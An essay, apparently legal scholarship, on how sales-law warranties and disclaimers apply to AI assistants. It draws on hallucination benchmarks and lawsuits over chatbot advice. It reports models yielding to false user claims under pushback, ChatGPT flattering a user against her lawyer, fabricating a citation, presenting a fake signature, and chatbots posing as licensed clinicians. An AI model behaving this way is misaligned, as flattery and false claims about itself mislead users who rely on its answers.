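A market average is useful only if someone measures it. One widely used test, AA-Omniscience from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread, is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. The rest are mostly admissions that it did not know. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at their highest effort settings.

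Suppose each model were asked 100 questions and got 60 right. The older one would give about 37 wrong answers and reply "I don't know" 3 times, while the newer one would give about 20 wrong answers and reply "I don't know" 20 times. Both would be wrong less than half the time, and they would do better on everyday questions, since these are hard. Later models answer more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the accuracy part of the test.

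Tests of news and public information use more ordinary questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the responses to 22 of the questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But some answers presented outdated figures as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In an earlier exercise, Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, and multiple models responded with misinformation.

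In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) published the largest comparison of news answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. These issues included missing or misleading sources, and 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had significant issues, down from 51% in an earlier BBC test. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of news answers, but the company is reporting on its own benchmark and counts small errors such as a wrong date.

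Results for consumer advice depend heavily on the question. Which?, the British consumers' association, scored ChatGPT 64% overall and Perplexity, the best tool in its test, 71%. In one question, according to TechRound, the testers deliberately gave the annual allowance for a tax-free savings account as £25,000 instead of £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected them. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed on 57% of financial questions. Saturn, a British financial technology company with a commercial interest in the subject, reportedly ran that test, so the figure needs some caution.

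A model's reliability also depends on how a conversation develops. Researchers backed by UNESCO and University College London tested 15 models on climate questions. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026), every model eventually abandoned accurate answers when the user pushed back, and accuracy on policy analysis fell to 33.8%.

These percentages cannot be averaged into one error rate for AI, because they measure different errors, from a missing source to a ruinous tax answer, and some tests deliberately use questions that models often get wrong. A court would need results for the kind of request in dispute, worded as people ordinarily word it, and would also need to look at the worst answers. The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on more than 22,000 questions and answers it had built from British government information. It found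 the models competitive with one another, but concluded that high variance and "long tails" undermine trust. If one model makes 20 small slips in a thousand answers and another makes 15 small slips and 5 dangerous errors, their error rates are the same, but only the first may be fit for questions about benefits or medicines.

### A market average that moves

Even with good measurements, "average" can mean several things. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The simple average is 9%, so ChatGPT would meet a requirement to do no worse than average. But if ChatGPT had 60% of the users, Gemini 35% and Perplexity 5%, the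 average weighted by users would be about 7%, and ChatGPT would fail with the same results.

Read literally, an average standard also fails as a minimum, because it rises each time an unfit model is withdrawn. Suppose five models have error rates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 11%. The average is 5%, so only the last is unfit. If its provider withdraws it, the average of the other four falls to 3.5%, and the models at 4% and 5% become unfit. If they are withdrawn too, the average falls to 2.5% and the model at 3% becomes unfit, which leaves only the best model on the market. "Average market level" is workable only as a band around what the market normally offers, and goods at the lower end must still pass.

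The band also moves quickly. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, performance that cost $20 a year ago costs about $1.50 today. Costs can fall even faster over a few months. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, a model it had first tested in September, at about 15% of the cost per task.

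Benchmarks also change. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known science test from its index because it was no longer difficult for the best models. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced more of the index and removed the easiest questions from AA-Omniscience. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the index in early September and 57 on the October version, although the model had not changed. An expert witness who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the product had deteriorated.

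Last year's model does not become unfit merely because this year's is better. American law generally judges goods as they were on delivery, and the damages rule that the court applied in *Isip* compares values at the time of acceptance. Someone who paid for a copy of a model's weights in 2025 is entitled to what was acceptable in 2025. For tort claims, the EU's new liability directive explicitly provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one is already on the market or appears later.

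A subscription is different because the provider keeps supplying the model and the customer keeps paying. If sales law applies to subscriptions at all, quality is most naturally judged at the start of each paid period. A subscriber who renews at $20 in December 2026 can compare the assistant with what $20 buys then. If the provider has kept her on a 2025 model without telling her, while competitors charge much less for something equally good, she can at least argue that the model no longer passes without objection in the trade. But a provider may also sell an old model cheaply, under its own name and with its release date, to deployers who have tested their software with it. There is no reason to call that model defective, because the buyers know what they are getting.

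The two main parts of merchantability therefore change at different rates. The standard the trade accepts rises with each release, while fitness for an ordinary purpose changes more slowly, since a letter to a landlord is no harder to write than it was last year. A model that was good enough to write that letter in 2025 is still good enough, even if it has fallen far behind in programming.

### When the whole trade falls short

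All 15 models in the climate study gave way to users who were wrong, so any of their providers could show that its model was typical. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) says the report warns of a "design flaw", which is a reason to doubt that being typical should be a defence.

In California, a product can meet the general standard of its trade and still breach the implied warranty of merchantability. The jury in *Isip* could find a breach if the car was either below the quality generally acceptable in the trade or unfit for its ordinary purpose. California's standard instruction on the warranty, CACI No. 3210, quotes *American Suzuki* on the minimum level of quality. Nothing in that phrase makes the minimum depend on competitors, so a whole trade can fall below it.

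Tort law has long accepted that an industry's usual precautions may be inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have avoided if they had received the weather forecasts by radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available device. The case concerned care rather than product quality, but it is also useful to ask what was available when judging a model.

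Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate fell by 41 percentage points and accuracy rose by 4 points. OpenAI reduced confident errors without giving up knowledge, which weakens the argument that providers can't remove hallucinations without making a model less useful. Now that one provider has shown that a model can decline to answer much more often when it would otherwise be wrong, and remain as useful, it is harder for the others to argue that users must expect the old rate.

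However, the minimum should not rise to whatever users would like. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. This does not make them all unmerchantable, because a subscription costs a small fraction of a salary, and people ordinarily buy an assistant for tasks such as drafting a report that an employee will correct. The result would be much more damaging to a provider that sold its model as a replacement for the employee.

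A weakness shared by all models is most serious when the user cannot detect the error and may act on it at once, as when a parent asks how much medicine to give a child. If no assistant can yet give such doses reliably enough, the model can admit that it is unsure and refer the parent to a pharmacist, just as it can admit uncertainty when asked to forecast share prices.

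## When a model must suit a user's particular purpose

Some uses, such as planning the wiring of a sailing boat, are too unusual to count as an ordinary purpose of a general-purpose model. American sales law has another implied warranty for such uses, in section 2-315 of the UCC. It arises if, when the parties make the contract, the seller has reason to know both what particular purpose the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose or supply suitable goods. The goods must then be fit for that purpose, unless the seller excludes the warranty.

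### What the buyer must prove

The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with the section, gives the example of shoes. People generally use shoes to walk on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer chose a pair for climbing mountains. If the soles come off on a rock face, the shoes were unfit for climbing, but they may still be merchantable because they were good enough for walking. One sale can carry both warranties. If the two conflict, the warranty of fitness for the particular purpose prevails, unless the buyer took responsibility for supplying the technical specifications.

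The buyer does not have to prove that the seller actually knew the purpose. The *Sales and Leases Outline* explains that it is enough if the circumstances reasonably indicate the purpose and the buyer's reliance, although in practice most buyers tell the seller what they want.

The buyer must actually rely on the seller's judgment. A climber who insists on a particular brand is trusting her own choice and gets no warranty, but she gets one if the seller recommended that brand for climbing. Courts used to deny the warranty more readily when a buyer asked for a specific product. Corman, in *Implied Sales Warranty of Fitness For Particular Purpose*, traces this restriction to an 1838 English case about a patented smoke-consuming furnace. The judge compared the buyer to someone who orders the bay horse in the third stall to draw his carriage. If the horse will not pull, that is the buyer's concern.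 American courts later applied the same restriction to fertiliser, oxen and hogs. Under the Code, asking for a product by name is only one piece of evidence about reliance, which helps AI users because nearly everyone subscribes to an assistant by name.

### Whether this is really an express warranty

Brain (2020), in *The Unnecessary Implied Warranty of Fitness for a Particular Purpose*, argues that the law should abolish this warranty and treat the same cases as express promises. Suppose a shop owner recommends a watch to a diver and mentions that it stays watertight down to 200 feet. Legally, that is an express warranty. If the diver instead asks for a watch that stays watertight down to 200 feet and the owner recommends the same model, the warranty is implied. Brain considers this distinction nonsense because the bargain is the same whoever mentions the depth first. By recommending the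 watch, the owner adopts the diver's requirement, and promises made by conduct generally have the same legal effect as promises made in words.

Whether a warranty is classed as express or implied can decide a case, because a seller can disclaim an implied warranty much more easily. Brain's main example adapts a New York case from 1965. The owner of a dry-cleaning shop wants a heating system that runs on spare steam from the shop's existing machine. A heating company takes measurements, does calculations and recommends a system, but it needs more steam than the machine can produce. A disclaimer in the contract defeats the owner's claim, although it would not have done so if the company had stated its promise explicitly.

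Brain's argument is persuasive when a buyer states a requirement and the seller responds to it. The best reply is that section 2-315 also covers sellers who never noticed the requirement. If a customer with a climbing rope over her shoulder asks which boots to buy for her trip, an inattentive shop assistant has reason to know that she wants them for climbing, even if he doesn't realize it. He cannot have adopted a purpose he failed to notice, so the duty must come from the law and not from a promise. Such cases are probably rare in shops, but they may be common in automated sales, where no employee is there to notice the buyer's purpose.

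EU law is closer to Brain's position. Directive 2019/770 requires digital content and services to suit a consumer's particular purpose only if she told the trader about that purpose by the time of the contract and the trader accepted it.

### Purposes that a user types into a conversation

A user who asks an assistant to draft a confidentiality agreement for her suppliers has stated her purpose clearly, but only to software. Under the Code's general rules, an organisation has notice of a fact once the fact reaches the individual conducting the transaction, or once it would have reached that person if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Because no individual conducts an online subscription, a provider could argue that it never has notice of anything in a conversation. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument, because it would let a seller avoid the warranty merely by replacing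 its sales staff with software.

A stronger argument for the provider is that its payment system has no access to the conversations. But the provider built both systems, and it may already use what people type. According to the complaint in the Winters case, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's memory in April 2025 to compile notes automatically from earlier conversations, and ChatGPT kept several about Winters. When Winters asked about a prostate test, Tech Justice Law alleges, ChatGPT asked whether the results were his own and offered to help with a treatment plan tailored to his symptoms. If a company's product asks users for their purposes and stores the answers, the company can hardly claim it had no reason to know those purposes.

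Timing is a bigger obstacle, because the seller must have reason to know the purpose "at the time of contracting". Suppose a subscriber pays on the first of each month and first mentions her suppliers on March 10. If the assistant drafts a faulty agreement that day, the warranty does not cover it, because she made the contract for March before she mentioned the purpose. The warranty could cover a faulty agreement drafted on April 5 if the April 1 payment makes a new contract, but not if the subscription is one continuing contract.

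Treating each renewal as a new contract seems more realistic when either side can cancel at the end of the month. The results are still odd, since a customer on an annual plan might wait almost a year for the same protection. She would also have to show that she renewed because she relied on the provider, not because she forgot to cancel. Timing is less of a problem for a developer who pays for each request, because he states his purpose and makes the purchase in the same message, unless a court looks only at the master agreement he signed at the start.

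Reliance on the provider's skill "to select or furnish" suitable goods is also less obvious than in a shoe shop, because the user chose the assistant before she described the task. But providers sometimes do select the model, as when ChatGPT began in August 2025 to choose automatically which of OpenAI's models would handle a request. Users may also rely on an assistant to ask for the information it needs. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants. Chatbots diagnosed 94% of cases correctly when researchers gave them the full clinical details, but people who used the chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time. Much of the error arose because users left out symptoms and the chatbots did not ask about them. A good shoe seller would ask which mountain the customer meant to climb.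 Similarly, an assistant may be unfit for a user's purpose if it knows that purpose but fails to ask an obvious question.

If every purpose a user typed created a warranty, the provider would again be guaranteeing competence at everything for $20 a month. The reliance requirement limits which purposes count. If the assistant replies that it cannot safely plan the boat's wiring and the user goes ahead anyway, she is relying on her own judgment.

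Australia's consumer law avoids part of the problem by extending the guarantee to services. If a consumer makes a particular purpose known, the service and "any product resulting from the services" must be reasonably fit for it, unless the consumer did not rely on the supplier or such reliance was unreasonable. An agreement drafted by a model could well be such a product, whether or not the model itself is goods.

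### The model's own assurances

Suppose the subscriber asks the assistant whether it can draft the agreement safely, and it replies that it can. The same answer from a salesperson would be strong evidence of reliance and might also be an express warranty.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and the airline refused the refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate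 legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

*Moffatt* does not bind American courts, and it concerned a careless statement, not a warranty. The statement was about a company's own fares, which the company could easily have checked. An assistant's claim about what it can do is similar, since the provider knows its product better than the user does. But an assistant's claim that a court will enforce a particular clause is about the outside world, and users know such answers can be wrong.

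The pending American case *Craddock v. OpenAI* goes further. The owner of a bridal design business alleges that she bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 to help with strategy and document drafting. She sent manufacturers confidentiality agreements that ChatGPT had generated, which she now considers incomplete and inconsistent. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that she also spent a night questioning ChatGPT's truthfulness, then asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It produced what it presented as an electronic signature and cited the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. She argues that the contract binds OpenAI. She also claims negligent and intentional misrepresentation, failure to warn, and violations of California and Colorado consumer law. She filed the suit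 on July 7, 2026, and it is before the federal court in San Francisco.

The E-SIGN Act prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. This does not settle the matter, because the parties would dispute whether ChatGPT's signature is attributable to OpenAI. OpenAI never presented ChatGPT as able to sign contracts on its behalf, and the Hangzhou court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise of compensation. Craddock's better argument is that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a business assistant, so ChatGPT's statements about the drafting it could do were part of the product's presentation.

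For a subscriber, an express warranty might work better than section 2-315. Under the drafters' comments on express warranties, an assurance that a seller gives after the sale can modify the contract without further payment. The model's "yes" on March 10 could then take effect that day instead of at the April renewal. This makes Brain's proposal more valuable to AI users than to divers, provided that a court attributes the "yes" to the provider.

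### Suits over legal and medical advice

In the other prominent case about legal documents, the user's opponent sued OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and her lawyer later told her she could not reopen it. She uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said he had, and she dismissed him. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), the insurer alleges that ChatGPT then wrote more than 60 filings for her across two lawsuits, including one with a fabricated citation.

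The insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI in Illinois in March 2026 for $10.3 million. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the legal process, and practising law without a licence. Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved to dismiss in May, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and cannot practise law or have the knowledge that these claims require. Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, and alleges that OpenAI knew of the conversations because it monitors chats. The case was still pending on October 9. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying fault lies in the product's design, because nothing in the system separated legal information from legal advice.

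OpenAI's argument about knowledge would help it less against a warranty claim, which requires only that the provider had reason to know the user's purpose. In the same motion, OpenAI called ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". A provider that praises its product's help to people without lawyers has shown that it knows of that purpose. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything, though Kalish accuses the company of being inconsistent.

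The medical suits have multiplied. Winters pleads eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and invasion of privacy, but no breach of warranty. The California courts have added the case to the coordinated ChatGPT proceedings. Three others illustrate the range:

- The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued on May 12, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes the allegation that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax and kratom. The suit also alleges unlicensed practice of medicine and seeks a pause of ChatGPT Health.
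- Bowen Wan's parents sued on October 27. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for giving up the epilepsy drug that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. She reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.
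- Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

These plaintiffs allege bodily injury, so they can sue in tort without proving that OpenAI had reason to know their purpose in advance. Craddock's complaint is closer to a typical warranty dispute, because she paid for the product and her losses are commercial. She would still have to show what OpenAI had reason to know about her purpose when she subscribed or renewed.

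### What providers and deployers owe

A deployer that turns a general model into a specialised tool changes which purposes are ordinary. If a company builds an algebra tutor on another company's model and sells it to parents, teaching algebra is the tutor's ordinary purpose, even though it may be a particular purpose of the model. The parents therefore need not tell anyone that they want the tutor to teach algebra. The table covers cases where sales law applies and nobody has made an express promise or excluded a warranty.

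| Who owes whom | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Deployer to parent | A tutor fit for teaching algebra |
| Deployer to parent who mentions a child's dyslexia before buying and asks for advice | A tutor fit for that child, if the deployer recommends it |
| Provider to deployer that asks which model suits an algebra tutor | A model fit for that job |
| Provider to deployer that tests several models and picks one | A model fit for ordinary use by developers |
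| Provider to parent | Usually nothing in contract; perhaps liability in tort if the model injures the child |

A deployer that runs its own tests therefore weakens its claim against the provider, even though a careful deployer should run them. ArentFox Schiff advises healthcare organisations to test tools against clinicians' performance before using them, and to negotiate compensation from vendors for errors such as underestimating how urgent a case is. The firm also warns that clinicians who approve a tool's assessments without exercising their own judgment risk negligence claims.

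Licensing laws may divide responsibility differently. The California statute that Winters invokes covers AI systems that imply they hold a healthcare licence, and it applies to anyone who "develops or deploys" such a system. A provider could therefore be liable alongside a clinic that built the offending product on the provider's model. In May Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed medical professionals, including one that invented a licence number. The state is treating the company as responsible for what its chatbots said about themselves, much as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*.

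Providers now sell specialised products themselves, such as ChatGPT Health, for which OpenAI promised separate encryption of health conversations (Hansen, *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). In early 2026 Anthropic released a legal plug-in for Claude that reviews contracts and sorts confidentiality agreements, and advised users to have a lawyer check the results. A buyer of either product hardly needs section 2-315, because the provider has advertised the use and so helped make it an ordinary one.

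Cars went through the same change. Corman found that early courts treated touring, or even getting from place to place, as a motorist's particular purpose. Once most people drove, these became ordinary purposes of a car, and fewer buyers sued over particular purposes. Health questions have already become an ordinary use of AI assistants, and that took much less time.

Failures are also easier to judge in a specialised product. ArentFox Schiff reports that, in an evaluation at Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. A provider would struggle to deny that recognising emergencies is an ordinary purpose of a health product, though it could dispute this for a general assistant. In May OpenAI announced a newer model and claimed a 71% reduction in factual problems in health answers, so a buyer would need to test the version she used.

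## Disclaimers and what makes them conspicuous

In the United States, a provider can avoid most of these duties by disclaiming them. Section 2-316 of the UCC allows a seller to exclude the warranties of merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all try to exclude both for American consumers. Their wording is careful, so whether the disclaimers hold depends mostly on where a user sees them and where she lives. A court that classed a hosted model as purely a service would not need section 2-316, but one that applied the Code by analogy would probably apply its disclaimer rules too.

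### How a seller excludes a warranty

A disclaimer of merchantability must mention merchantability and, if written, must be conspicuous. A disclaimer of fitness for a particular purpose must be written and conspicuous, but its wording can be general. FindLaw's copy of California's version of the statute sets out a simpler method, which is to sell the goods "as is", "with all faults", or with other words that people would commonly understand to mean there is no implied warranty. The statute doesn't expressly require an "as is" clause to be conspicuous, but many courts do, because a hidden one would surprise the buyer just as much. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* explains that the section protects buyers from "unexpected and unbargained language of disclaimer".

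Disclaimers are much weaker against express promises. The first subsection, reproduced in the Vermont General Assembly's *Exclusion or modification of warranties*, requires a court to read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can. Otherwise, the disclaimer fails. A provider that advertises 98% accuracy on tax questions therefore can't withdraw the figure in its terms. Spoken promises are harder to enforce because, as Fortnow and Kim note, a clause making the written terms the entire agreement may keep evidence of those promises out of court. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) contain such a clause, but it replaces only "prior or contemporaneous agreements", so it may not cover an assurance that ChatGPT gives months after the user subscribed.

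A buyer who examined the goods as fully as she wished before buying, or refused to examine them, also has no implied warranty against defects that an examination ought to have revealed. Under the official comment, what it ought to have revealed depends on the buyer's skill. Many people use a free assistant for months before they pay, which is a kind of examination. They should have noticed that it writes stiff letters, but a layperson would be unlikely to discover that one in fifty of the drug doses it gives is wrong. A deployer that had run 10,000 test questions would find it harder to complain about such errors. The free version may also run a different model from the paid one, so using it may reveal little about what the subscriber is buying.

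### The test for conspicuousness

A term is conspicuous if a reasonable person against whom it operates ought to have noticed it. Until recently, the Code's definition gave examples, such as a heading in capitals at least as large as the surrounding text, or body text in larger or contrasting type. The Washington State Legislature notes that the 2022 amendments delete these examples. Under the amendments, courts must consider the "totality of the circumstances", according to JD Supra's *On Being Conspicuous*. The new official comment lists factors that suit websites better, including the placement of a hyperlink and the effort it takes to reach the term.

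In *Cate v. Dover* (1990), the owner of a transmission repair shop bought three vehicle lifts that never worked properly. The warranty sheet had a large blue heading that invited customers to take the new five-year warranty and "tear it apart", but the disclaimer appeared further down, in the same type and colour as the surrounding text. The Texas Supreme Court held that the disclaimer was not conspicuous. It added that an inconspicuous disclaimer still binds a buyer who actually knew about it, because it cannot surprise him.

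In *Hou-Tex v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), an oil company drilled a dry well because a bug in a mapping program had put the site in the wrong place. A geological contractor had licensed the program under terms that disclaimed the implied warranties. A Texas appeals court enforced the disclaimer against the oil company, although the company was not a party to the licence. If other courts follow this reasoning, a provider's disclaimer to a deployer could defeat a warranty claim by the deployer's customers, even though they have never seen the disclaimer.

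Many lawyers rely on capital letters to make disclaimers conspicuous. Google (2026) tells American users that the law requires it to use capitals. This overstates the rule, because they were only ever one way to make a term conspicuous. In *In re Bassett* (2002), a federal appeals court remarked that lawyers who think the caps lock key instantly makes text conspicuous are deluded. In *ALL-CAPS*, Arbel and Toler (2020) tested the practice and found that capitals did not appreciably improve readers' understanding of the terms, and may have worsened it for older readers. A paragraph in capitals stands out from the page but is harder to read than the text around it.

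### Agreeing to terms online

A disclaimer has no effect unless the user agreed to the terms that contain it. If the user did not click an "I agree" box, American courts generally look for reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an action that clearly shows assent. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), a federal appeals court found both on an uncluttered registration screen with a notice near the button that creating an account meant accepting the linked terms. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), another appeals court found neither, because the notice was in tiny grey type and did not explain that clicking "continue" meant agreement.

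In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the same court refused to enforce the terms of a subscription. One of the company's screens told users that they agreed to the terms by "signing up", but the button read "Continue". These disputes were about arbitration clauses, but a disclaimer in the same document would also have failed.

OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) both provide that people agree to them by using the service. That clause alone would be weak evidence of assent, because users have to find the terms to read it. Account registration and pop-up notices are better evidence. When Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025, existing users saw a pop-up and had until October 8 to accept (Anthropic, 2025).

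Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, observe that courts now readily enforce online terms that would not have counted as contracts in an earlier era. They also note that such terms bind only people who deal with the company. A child who takes a wrong dose is therefore not bound by terms that only her mother accepted.

### What the main providers' terms exclude

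The table summarises the American consumer terms of the three providers. The last row assumes a subscriber who has paid $20 a month for a year.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied warranties | "As is"; excludes merchantability and fitness by name | The same | The same |
| Warranties from usage of trade | Excludes them by name | Excludes them by name | Does not name them |
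| Reliance on answers | Not as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice | Not without independently confirming them | Not for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice |
| Most the user can recover | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| Limit for this subscriber | $240 | $120 | $240 |

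If a wrong tax answer cost this subscriber a $3,000 penalty, she would recover at most 8% of it from OpenAI or Google and 4% from Anthropic, even if she proved a breach. But under section 2-719 of the Code, a limit on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce.

Some terms are hard to reconcile with how people use these products. OpenAI forbids using output "relating to a person" for medical or other important decisions about that person. Read literally, this would prohibit a parent from acting on an answer about her child's dose. It is difficult to see how OpenAI could rely on this term while selling a product called ChatGPT Health.

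OpenAI also requires arbitration, a private procedure without a judge or jury, except for small claims or when the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account. Courts are therefore likely to issue few public rulings on whether its disclaimer is conspicuous. Anthropic sends disputes to the courts in San Francisco, and Google sends them to the courts in Santa Clara County.

Other providers' terms are similar. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on November 6, 2025. Two people coded each service's documents against 59 questions, then resolved their differences. All six services disclaimed warranties and none gave any assurance of accuracy, whether or not the user paid. A subscriber who dislikes one provider's disclaimer therefore gains little by switching to another.

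Some providers use different terms in Europe. OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In its European terms, Anthropic still supplies the service "as is" and disclaims fitness and merchantability, but also states that nothing limits the user's rights to services that are of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. A lawyer can reconcile the two clauses, but a consumer who read only the first would probably conclude that she had no rights.

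Google's terms seem to vary by country in whether they include an "as is" clause. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded in May that Google had replaced the clause with a commitment to "reasonable skill and care", but the same update shows the country version changing from the United States to Vietnam. The July version for the United States still has the "as is" clause.

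### Three places for a disclaimer

The full disclaimer usually appears only on the terms page. It names merchantability, and its capitals stand out from the surrounding text, so it would have fit the Code's old examples of conspicuous terms. Under the 2022 test, a court can also consider that the user had to follow a link and scroll through a long document to find it. Anthropic's disclaimer, for example, is in the eleventh of thirteen sections. A court might still enforce such a disclaimer, since many courts accept hyperlinked terms, but it should not do so because of the capitals alone.

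A typical sign-up screen links to the terms and states that the user agrees to them. This statement can make the terms part of the contract, but it does not itself exclude any warranty. A provider would be safest putting the disclaimer on that screen, next to the payment button. A sentence such as "We sell this assistant as is, with no guarantee that its answers are right" would be short, clear and hard to miss. Providers may fear that it would put customers off, which is good reason to think that customers do not already know the answers come with no guarantee.

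Users see the disclaimer under the chat box far more often than they see the terms. In ChatGPT, it has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The lettering is small, but it stays on the screen while the user types.

| Placement | Does the user see it before paying? | Does it exclude the warranty in words? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms page | Only if she follows the link | Yes | Uncertain; stronger if the link was prominent and she clicked to agree |
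| Sign-up screen with a link | Yes | No | Makes the terms binding |
| Disclaimer on the sign-up screen itself | Yes | Yes | Probably valid where the law allows exclusion |
| Line under the chat box | Usually, if she used the free version first | No | Lowers reasonable expectations |

The line under the chat box does not exclude the warranty of merchantability, because it neither mentions merchantability nor makes plain that there is no implied warranty. It describes the product, and a buyer does not give up her right to a product that is fit for use just by knowing it has weaknesses, in the same way that a ladder with a label warning of falls must still have sound rungs.

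The line does affect what fitness requires. The diner in the fish chowder case had to expect an occasional bone, and a user who reads that an assistant can make mistakes has to expect an occasional mistake and should check a tax deadline before relying on it. But "can make mistakes" suggests that mistakes are fairly unusual, so it would not excuse an assistant that got half its tax answers wrong. "Important info" also cannot cover everything that matters to the user. If she had to look up every answer elsewhere, the assistant would be of little use for finding things out, which is one of its ordinary purposes.

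Checking also has to be practical. A user can check a train time in seconds, but a subtle error in a 20-page contract may take a lawyer hours to find. The warning should therefore protect the provider more for the train time than for the contract.

### How regulators and courts have treated warnings

The best-known American decision on such warnings, *Walters v. OpenAI*, is a defamation case. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, ChatGPT accurately summarised the excerpts he pasted in. When he gave it only a link to the complaint, it invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of financial misconduct. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl realised within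 90 minutes that the summary was false and did not publish it.

Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial on May 19, 2025. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, partly because of the repeated warnings. She also found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care through its work to reduce hallucinations and its "robust and recurrent warnings". ABA Journal also reports that an OpenAI expert found further warnings and contradictions in the output itself.

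The decision gives providers only limited support. Riehl had previously seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses", and he knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. A parent asking about medicine may have neither Riehl's experience nor any clue that the answer is wrong. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. In the blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman warns that the case was too weak to draw many lessons from, and that if such disclaimers were always enough, there would be no point in bringing defamation suits over hallucinations.

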